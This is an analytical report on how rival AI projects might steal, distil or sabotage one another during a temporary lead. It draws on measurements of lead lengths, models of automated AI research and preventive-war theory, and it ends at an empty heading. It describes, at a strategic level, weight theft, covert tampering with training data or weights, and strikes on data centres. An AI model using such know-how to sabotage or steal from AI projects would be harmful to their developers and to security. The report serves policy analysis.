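# Sabotage, theft and deterrence between rival AI projects during temporary leads

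## Temporary leads and what a rival can do about them

A temporary lead is a period in which one advanced artificial intelligence (AI) project, run by a company or a government, is measurably ahead of its rivals but observers expect them to catch up. During that period, a rival can keep working on its own project, copy the leader's work, steal it, or damage the leader's project before the lead becomes permanent.

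Suppose Alder, a laboratory in one country, finishes a system that can do most of the work of its own research engineers. Birch, its rival in another country, is six months behind and, judging by its record, would normally catch up. But Alder can now use its system to build the next one, which is known as automated AI research. If this doubles Alder's pace, Birch will fall further behind. In six months, Birch will reach the point where Alder is today, but Alder will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace and will be twelve months ahead. Six months after that, the gap will be eighteen months.

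Nobody at Birch knows whether the doubling is real. If it is, it could lead to a decisive advantage, a superiority so large that rivals can no longer defend their interests. Alder's government may sincerely promise never to use such an advantage, but it cannot bind whoever holds office once the advantage exists. Political scientists call a rising power's inability to guarantee its future restraint a commitment problem. So Birch and its government must decide whether to wait, copy, steal or attack before they know which forecast is right.

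### What a frontier project consists of

Alder is a frontier project, meaning a company's or state's effort to build the most capable AI systems of its time. It needs specialised chips, data centres to hold them, a lot of electricity, training data, skilled staff, and methods (the "algorithms"). It produces model weights, the numbers learned in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model.

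Weights are the easiest part to copy because they are a computer file. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that they are the product of a developer's large spending on data, algorithms and computing power, so a thief benefits from all of it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains for models whose makers publish the weights.

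Stolen methods take longer to become useful than stolen model weights, but they may be more valuable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, when better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. They argue that stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen technique gives the thief the ability to build models and can carry over to several generations of them. Some techniques can be described in a few sentences, and experts at their workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. But a training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Some techniques also give an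 advantage for only weeks, though others do so for years.

A rival cannot quickly copy chips and data centres, but it can damage them. A data centre is fixed in place and depends on power and cooling. According to Mint's *Decoded*, damage to either can shut a site down even if the servers survive. Replacement is slow and expensive. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity, including servers and infrastructure.

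An experienced staff is hard to copy or damage. A rival can hire a few people away or blackmail an insider, but much of what a large team knows about making a training run work is never written down. An attack leaves that knowledge in place unless it involves violence against the staff. A project that loses its machines therefore keeps much of what it needs to start again, if it can replace them.

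### A rival's options, in order of violence

| Option | Who can do it | What the rival gains | What the leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Any company or state | Knowledge of what is possible | Surprise |
| Distillation | Anyone with access to the model's answers | Some of the model's abilities, cheaply | Part of the commercial value of its lead |
| Theft of secrets or weights | States, companies using insiders, some criminals | Know-how, or a working model | Exclusive use; the project itself continues |
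| Covert digital sabotage | Mainly states, or insiders working for them | Time | Training progress and trust in its own results |
| Physical attack | States | Time | Buildings, chips, possibly lives |

Observation is mostly legal and everybody does it. Published test results, and the speed and style of a model's answers, can reveal part of its design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. States can also study satellite pictures of construction sites. None of this hurts the leader directly, but it shapes what the rival believes. A rival that overestimates Alder's progress may turn to more harmful methods.

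Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers routinely use it legitimately, but a company can also send millions of questions to a rival's model against the owner's rules and train on the answers. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* describes this as a way to acquire capabilities in less time and at lower cost. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on a large scale since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). PC Gamer reported that China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander". Distillation works only on a model that the rival can question, so Birch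 cannot distil Alder's best system if Alder keeps it for internal use.

Theft gets around that limit. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarises the security company's work with RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights and describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 techniques. The roughly twenty experts they consulted rated the human routes, such as drawing secrets out of employees, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. These ratings are judgements and not a count of real thefts, but they are plausible given what is being stolen.

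Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project's training, computers, staff or supplies, by digital or physical means. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest description of how a state might carry it out. It proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Spies first identify targets. Insiders then tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers covertly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary poor result because the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. If covert methods fail, the state can escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to strikes on the data centres, and then to wider hostilities.

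Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same rung as covertly degrading a training run. The two may be equally provocative, but their effects are very different. In the invented case, suppose Birch steals Alder's weights on the first day and has the chips to run them. Birch now has the same automated researcher, and the gap shrinks towards zero, apart from whatever Alder's staff know that isn't in the weights. Suppose instead that Birch stops Alder's work for three months. The gap falls from six months to three, but Alder then resumes at double speed, and by the six-month mark Birch is six months behind again. Sabotage on its own only postpones the problem, so an attacker has to repeat it, use the delay well, or target something that takes a very long time to replace.

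Physical attack comes closest to that last possibility. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Mint. Hindustan Times reported that damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the facilities, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere, many from backups. This suggests that bombing an AI project would destroy its computing power more reliably than its weights, which the owner can store in several places.

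In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. The centres housed three supercomputers built with American Nvidia chips. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* described the strikes as part of a series that appeared to target Moscow's AI plans, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* noted that nobody had confirmed the 63-megawatt site at Kaluga as the intended target. The attacks in Russia and the Gulf differ from the one Birch's government is considering. They took place during existing wars. The Gulf sites were cloud facilities, far smaller than the typical AI data centre, and Russia, short of advanced chips and engineers, was not leading the AI race.

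Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leave open whether a government would do the same in peacetime. They note that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that past sabotage of rival programmes mostly happened in wartime. But the cyberattacks they cite on the Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes took place without a war, unlike the Allied campaign against Nazi Germany's bomb project. Governments may be much slower to bomb a rival's project than to launch a cyberattack against it.

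### Prevention, deterrence and assurance

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Birch's government would be carrying one out if it wrecked Alder's training run because of what Alder might be able to do in two years. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered something similar in the early 1960s, when it weighed crippling China's nuclear programme. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes that its rival is about to strike, as when Birch's government bombs a data centre tonight because it expects a cyberattack from there tomorrow. The case for a preventive attack therefore depends on evidence about the rival's future power, while the case for a pre-emptive one depends on evidence that the rival is about to attack. Writers on AI often blur the two. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, call a state-run superintelligence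 project vulnerable to "preemptive attack", although the danger they describe lies in what the project may later produce.

Alder's side wants to discourage all of this. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker in return. The Yandex strikes give an idea of what that looks like, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes them as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed. For example, since the Iranian strikes, Emirati officials have floated building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them, according to Hindustan Times. Barnett and Scher say that either form of deterrence requires a clear line that the other side must not cross, and a way to monitor whether it has. The deterrer also needs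 the ability and the will to act, and the other side has to weigh its potential losses and gains roughly as expected.

Threats work badly on someone who expects to suffer whatever they do. If Birch's government thinks that holding back means being at Alder's mercy in two years, the threat of punishment next week may not stop it. Strategists therefore pair deterrence with assurance, which means convincing a rival that it will not be harmed if it holds back. The Treaty on Open Skies is a modest example. Its members let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory so that each could check that the others were not secretly preparing for war.

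### Why companies and states behave differently

If Alder and Birch are private companies in the same country, most of the danger goes away. Alder can sue over stolen trade secrets, and prosecutors can charge anyone who breaks into its servers or sets fire to its buildings. Birch could lose customers and revenue by waiting, but few managers would risk prison to prevent that. Companies therefore tend to keep to the milder actions, where the gains are real and wrongdoing is hard to prove.

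No central authority can compel states to obey or protect them from one another. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states therefore rely on their own strength, and that a rival's sudden rise alarms them even if the rival has threatened nobody. The prospect of retaliation and of losing trade and allies holds a state back. But a state also has tools that no company has, from intelligence services to missiles, and it may believe that its survival is at stake.

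The hard cases lie in between, because many frontier projects are companies with rivals in other countries. An American laboratory can close the accounts of a Chinese company that distils its models, but it will struggle to enforce a judgment in China, so governments take up the dispute. PC Gamer reported that, after the White House accusation in April 2026, the administration planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. This is deterrence by denial, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that it would frighten China's laboratories. State force can also reach companies, as when Iran's drones hit the property of a private American company. If a state ever attacks a frontier project, the victim may well be a firm whose government must then decide whether to treat the attack as one on itself.

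### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a state attacked a rival's frontier project to stop a breakthrough. Estimates of the risk have to come from indirect evidence, and each kind bears on a different question:

- Measurements of model performance: how long do leads last, and are they growing or shrinking?
- The theory of preventive war: when would a state that expects to fall behind find it rational to attack?
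- Game models of AI races: how do the incentives to race or sabotage change with the size of the lead and what each side knows?
- The nuclear record: what did states actually do as a rival approached the bomb, and how much time did it buy them?
- Reported thefts from AI companies: which of the milder options do rivals already use?
- Technical assessments of sabotage: how many weeks or months could an attack cost a project that is trying to recover?
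- Crisis exercises: what do experienced people choose when they have to decide under pressure and with poor information?
- The debate over deterrence and assurance: which threats and promises could a frightened rival believe?

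## Measurements of how long AI leads last

AI companies often overtake one another. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has held the top place for even a third as long. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

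A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because the model that takes over often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini reached the top in September 2024 and stayed there for 96 days, until o1 replaced it and stayed for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. In 2025, its o3-pro and GPT-5 together led for about four months.

Some of the changes in the lead are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, it led by 1.3 points, but the uncertainty range around each score spans more than nine points. Epoch says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

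According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models, but each time American companies had already released better ones.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers express a gap in months by finding an older model from the leader that performed about as well as the follower's newest model, then counting the months between the two releases. Many of them compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This is also roughly a comparison of the United States with China, since Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek make the strongest open models.

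Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, publish measurements of AI leads. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general figure from outside data, while its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's own tests of hacking skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science and mathematics as well as hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's comparisons over time. A pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), analysed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, cites an estimate drawn from dozens of tests.

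| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, overall | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, overall | About 6 months |
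| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 against American models, overall | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, overall | 6.5 months |

Most of these figures fall between four and seven months, but they show no clear trend. AISI's earlier tests put the open models of 2025 six to ten months behind on hacking, so that gap seemed to have narrowed by July 2026. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from a different test and a newer model, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5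 made in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen.

The measured lead also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave the models 70 short problems, ranging from ones a novice could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Still, an automated researcher would have to do long unsupervised work, which the network test resembles more closely, so the larger gap may be more relevant.

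### What the scores miss

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed the American frontier vary widely with the test used. Using an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind. On Epoch's broader index the gap was about five months. The Decoder reported that AISI and CAISI tested it jointly and found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. In Moonshot's announcement, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests, but none of the 35 covered hacking or serious mathematics.

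Followers may also look closer to the leader than they are on well-known public tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in April and May 2026. CAISI checked this with an unpublished test in which models must rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model from February. It scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, though the two were only six points apart on a well-known public coding test.

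A gap in test scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months. In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But most tests have a maximum score, and once the leader is near it, the gap in scores will shrink whether or not the gap in abilities does.

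Even a good measurement in months is backward-looking. In the invented case, it measures how long ago Alder was where Birch, the follower, is now. Birch's government would rather know how long Birch will take to reach Alder's current position, and the two numbers differ if the companies are moving at different speeds. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026 to match it, although Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was only about five months. This forecast addresses what the government wants to know, but it deserves less trust than the backward-looking figure because it relies on fitted trend lines and has a range of roughly seven to twelve months.

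All of these tests also leave out models that a company has built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. In July scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out in early September, which fits the suspicion but doesn't establish when the companies finished them.

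The difference between the countries is far larger in computing power than in scores. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and makes about 50 times as much. The second ratio is higher because China relies heavily on American chips, which its companies buy, smuggle or rent in foreign data centres. By the end of 2027, these chips are expected to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power. Renting makes the national totals hard to interpret, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia that the Chinese government doesn't control.

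A test measures how well one copy of a model performs, but what a state can do with AI also depends on how many copies it can run. If both countries devoted the same share of their chips to models of the same size, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one. The models differ in size, though, and the open ones are cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Using a cheaper model can partly make up for a chip shortage, but only if that model is good enough for the job.

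### Why leads are short and what could lengthen them

AI progress is so fast that a leader who pauses can quickly lose ground. The length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, so a leader that takes four months over its next release gives a rival time for a whole doubling. Ideas also leak, and a follower knows that a result is possible and roughly how to pursue it. Imitation also takes few resources. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models.

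Without such help, China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, according to an estimate that 80,000 Hours also reports. A rough calculation gives a similar lag. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, and a finding that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these trends increase a developer's effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power is about fourteen and a half months behind. This assumes that both countries' stocks grow equally fast and that both draw on the same ideas. Other estimates of the yearly reduction in computing needs run as high as tenfold, which would shorten the lag.

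The measured gap of six and a half months is about half what one would expect from the difference in chips. A follower can't easily catch up by buying more computing power, since five of the largest cloud companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would benefit from tighter controls, but the rough calculation also supports its argument. If the United States closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation, its lead might grow towards a year without any American breakthrough.

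### Automated AI research

Having more chips would matter even more if AI systems did the research, because the company with the most computing power could run the most AI researchers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure is a self-assessment because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

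These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. However, its share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and if this growth continues, the remaining human work will soon limit the pace much less.

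Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would make progress speed up by itself. Their basic model has two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and capability is what the resulting models can do. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. With the number of researchers and chips held fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if

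*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Each letter stands for a percentage response to a 1% change:

- *a* is how much faster new improvements arrive when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. Studies of other industries put it well below 1, since the easiest ideas tend to go first.
- *b* is how much faster improvements arrive when AI models are 1% more capable.
- *c* is how much more capable the models become when the algorithms are 1% more efficient.

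If the sum is 1.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by 1.2%, and the growth rate rises even if the company adds no people or chips. If the sum is 0.8, growth slows unless the company keeps adding them.

Cunningham and colleagues put existing data into a fuller version of this model and found that AI capabilities would accelerate by themselves if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. They think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

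Another bottleneck may still limit growth after the threshold is crossed. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and making that process even cheaper saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates where AI can easily check its own work and stalls when the remaining parts hold it back. A shortage of chips for experiments could also end a spurt. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

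It is also unclear whether a spurt would be limited to the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that improvements they share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In that case, all of them would speed up and the gap in months might hardly change. A leader would pull away only if it could keep its improvements to itself, or if its rivals lacked the chips to use them.

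### An illustrative calculation

The starting gap and doubling time in this example match the estimates above, and the other numbers are invented. Alder is 6.5 months ahead of Birch, and both companies double their capability every four months. A lead of 6.5 months is 1.625 doublings, so Alder's system is about 3 times as capable as Birch's. If capability means the length of task a system can complete, Alder's can do a three-day job when Birch's can do a one-day job.

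Automated research then cuts Alder's doubling time to one month for half a year. Over those six months, Alder's capability doubles six times, a factor of 64, while Birch's doubles one and a half times, a factor of about 2.8. The ratio between them grows from 3.1 to about 70 (3.1 × 64 ÷ 2.8). The table also includes a milder case, in which Alder's pace doubles.

| Alder's doubling time for six months | Alder's advantage afterwards | Time Birch needs to reach Alder's new level |
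|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no change) | 3 times | 6.5 months |
| 2 months | 9 times | 12.5 months |
| 1 month | 70 times | About 2 years |

If Alder stopped completely after its spurt, Birch would catch up in about two years. If Alder instead returned to its old pace, Birch would stay two years behind for as long as both kept to that pace.

But suppose Birch gets the same spurt when its system reaches the level at which Alder's spurt began, 6.5 months after Alder reached it. Alder's advantage still peaks at about 70, but six months later it is back to 3. Birch is never more than 6.5 months behind, so anyone who measured the lead only in months would notice nothing unusual. Whether Birch can repeat Alder's spurt depends largely on whether it has enough chips to run its own automated researchers, so a large difference in computing power is worrying even while the gap in test scores stays small.

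Suppose Birch's government thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder's doubling time will fall to one month and Birch will be unable to follow, and otherwise expects no change. Its average forecast for six months from now is an Alder advantage of about 10, and roughly 7 of that comes from the unlikely case. If it thought the chance was only 1%, the average would be below 4. Two governments could therefore agree on the size of today's lead and still differ greatly in how alarmed they are. Because states attack preventively in response to the gap they expect, their disagreement about the future may matter more than the measurement of today's lead.

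Better tests would settle only part of this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* suggests that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. Secrecy adds to the problem. If Alder keeps each new model to itself for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, then at the normal pace its best system is about a quarter more capable than anything Birch has seen. During the spurt it would be 2.6 times as capable. Birch's information would then be most outdated when Birch most needed to be right. If no spurt were happening, Alder would have trouble proving it without opening up its research.

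## Theory of preventive attack and its application to AI

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments could in principle both end up better off by negotiating a division of whatever they are fighting over. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One reason he gave is that each side knows more about its own strength than the other does, and has a reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which one side may soon be strong enough to break any deal made today.

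Preventive war follows from the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't believe the rival will ever attack. In the invented case of the two laboratories, Birch's government could therefore consider attacking Alder, the leader, even if nobody at Alder or in its government planned to start a war.

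A rising state can try to compensate its rival in advance with concessions. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) explains that this can fail when the shift in power is large and fast, because everything the rising state can hand over today may be worth less than what its rival stands to lose. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival content with a series of modest concessions.

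Jack Levy's "Preventive War: Concept and Propositions" (2011) describes the motive for preventive war as a belief that fighting now is better than fighting later, because one's relative power is declining. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually isn't. A government planning a preventive attack therefore has a reason to call it pre-emptive.

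### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the two countries dispute something worth 1 today and another 1 later, such as influence over a region. If they fight today, Birch's country expects to get 0.7 of it in both periods, or 1.4 in total, before subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits until Alder's breakthrough has changed the balance of power, a war would bring it only 0.1.

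Both governments would do better to split the stakes 70 to 30 in both periods without fighting, because each would get what it expects from a war and save the cost. But Alder's government would have no reason to keep to the deal in the second period. A war then would give Birch's country 0.1, minus perhaps 0.05 for the cost of fighting, so it would have to settle for 0.05.

Alder's government can credibly offer Birch's country at most everything today and 0.05 later, or 1.05 in total. Compared with fighting a war that cost nothing, accepting this offer would give Birch's country 0.3 more today but 0.65 less later, leaving it 0.35 worse off. It therefore gains by fighting if the war costs it less than 0.35.

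A strike may also fail. Suppose it costs 0.2, including any fighting that follows. Birch's country has 0.7 today. It keeps 0.7 in the second period if the strike averts the shift, and gets 0.1 if it doesn't. If the probability of success is *q*, the strike is better than the best peaceful offer when

0.7 + 0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) − 0.2 > 1.05

which means that *q* must be above 0.75.

This standard is hard to meet because a strike counts as a success only if it prevents the shift, not if it just delays it. Suppose the strike is certain to hit its target but holds Alder back for only half of the second period. Birch's country then gets 0.7 for half of that period and 0.1 for the other half. After subtracting the losses from the strike, its total is 0.9, so it would have done better to accept the offer.

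Nuclear weapons can remove the incentive to strike. Suppose the strike carries a 2% chance of nuclear retaliation, which Birch's government considers ten times as bad as losing all of one period's stakes. This raises the expected loss from striking by 0.2, to 0.4, so even a strike certain to succeed would no longer be worthwhile.

But this protection weakens if waiting also seems to risk destruction. Suppose Birch's government believes there is a 5% chance that Alder's country will use its new strength to destroy it, and considers this as bad as nuclear retaliation. The value of accepting the offer then falls from 1.05 to 0.55. If a failed strike leaves the danger in place, attacking now is the better choice when the chance of success is above about 59%, even with the nuclear risk included.

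### When nobody knows whether the rival is arming

The example so far assumes that Birch's government knows the shift is coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro drop this assumption in "Known Unknowns" (2014). They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in military strength, so a rival can try to deter that decision. If the rival could see every investment perfectly, its threat of attack would stop the other side from arming, and there would be neither a shift nor a war.

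The danger comes from investments that a state can hide until they are complete. Its rival knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence, sometimes when the target wasn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming.

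The worked example shows why. Suppose Alder's government insists that there is no breakthrough and offers no concessions. Birch's country could launch a strike that was certain to work, but it would lose 0.2 by doing so. It would lose 0.65 from a real breakthrough, so it does better to strike once its government puts the chance of a breakthrough above about 31%. If its estimates are accurate, about seven in ten strikes at that threshold would hit a project that posed no threat. If it lost only 0.05 by striking, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and more than nine in ten would hit such a project.

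AI development is only partly visible. In his essay in the RAND collection, Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, notes that AI development depends on vast and trackable computing resources. But a rival that knows where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for or how good the methods are. Birch's government might see Alder's new data centre in satellite images without knowing whether the system inside can do the work of a research engineer.

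Perfect visibility might not keep the peace in AI, although it does in Debs and Monteiro's model, because a threat of attack might not deter investment. A state that builds weapons in response to a rival can drop the programme if the rival threatens to attack. But companies train AI models mainly to sell them, and Alder would lose customers and investors by stopping. Its government might therefore refuse to order a halt, even if it had no military ambitions.

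### An assessment of the risk for AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might go to war to gain the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. After analysing three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

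Clark (2025) sets out the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research. Each corresponds to a number in the worked example. The table starts with a strike that costs 0.2 and is certain to succeed, then changes one number at a time.

| Variable | Starting assumption | Waiting becomes better if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | What Birch's country could win in a war falls from 0.7 to 0.1 | It falls no lower than 0.25 |
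| Effectiveness of preventive action | Certain to avert the shift | The chance of success is below 75% |
| Cost of preventive action | 0.2 | The cost is above 0.35 |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | Alder's country is certain to exploit its strength | There is more than about a 23% chance that it will hold back |

The thresholds are invented, but they show that an improvement in any one of the four can be enough to prevent an attack. In the last row, for example, Birch's government can think that Alder's government will probably exploit its advantage and still prefer to wait.

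For AI, the expected shift depends on how quickly a new system changes a country's economy and armed forces. Burdette and Demelash think slow adoption lowers the risk of preventive attack, because rivals may expect to have time to catch up. Systems that improved themselves and quickly altered the military balance would raise that risk. The second and third variables depend partly on how AI projects are built. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading development over several hardened data centres, so that no single strike could stop it.

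The fourth variable covers both the fear of war and the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, either of which may lead a government to attack. According to Burdette and Demelash, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without escalating to a general war. The need for all of these beliefs is a good reason to expect such attacks to be rare. But the beliefs aren't independent, since a government convinced of its rival's hostility may also be readier to believe the worst about the rival's technology.

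The finding about monopolies is more surprising because discussions of sabotage, including the MAIM proposal, usually cast the follower as the attacker. In terms of the four variables, the leader might be more dangerous because it can already see what its AGI does, while a follower has to act on a forecast. The leader might also use AGI to reduce its losses from an attack or make the attack more likely to succeed. But a leader may be able to stay ahead peacefully, and AGI doesn't remove the follower's nuclear weapons. If the follower is only four to seven months behind, as most current measurements suggest, the leader would also have little time to decide. Still, Birch has reason to fear an attack from Alder's side, and Alder has reason to fear one from Birch's.

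The conclusion that war is unlikely is a judgement without a numerical estimate, and it doesn't cover everything a rival might do. The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also describes the probability of war as low, but compares the two motives in terms of "preventive attacks", a wider category. A covert cyberattack that ruins a training run might not start a war, so such an attack could be much more likely than war without contradicting either version.

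A related article, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", treats preventive war as one of six routes from AI to conflict. According to RAND's summary, its four authors think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. This conclusion agrees with Burdette and Demelash's, but Burdette co-wrote both works, so the article adds little independent support.

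### Whether AI would overcome nuclear deterrence

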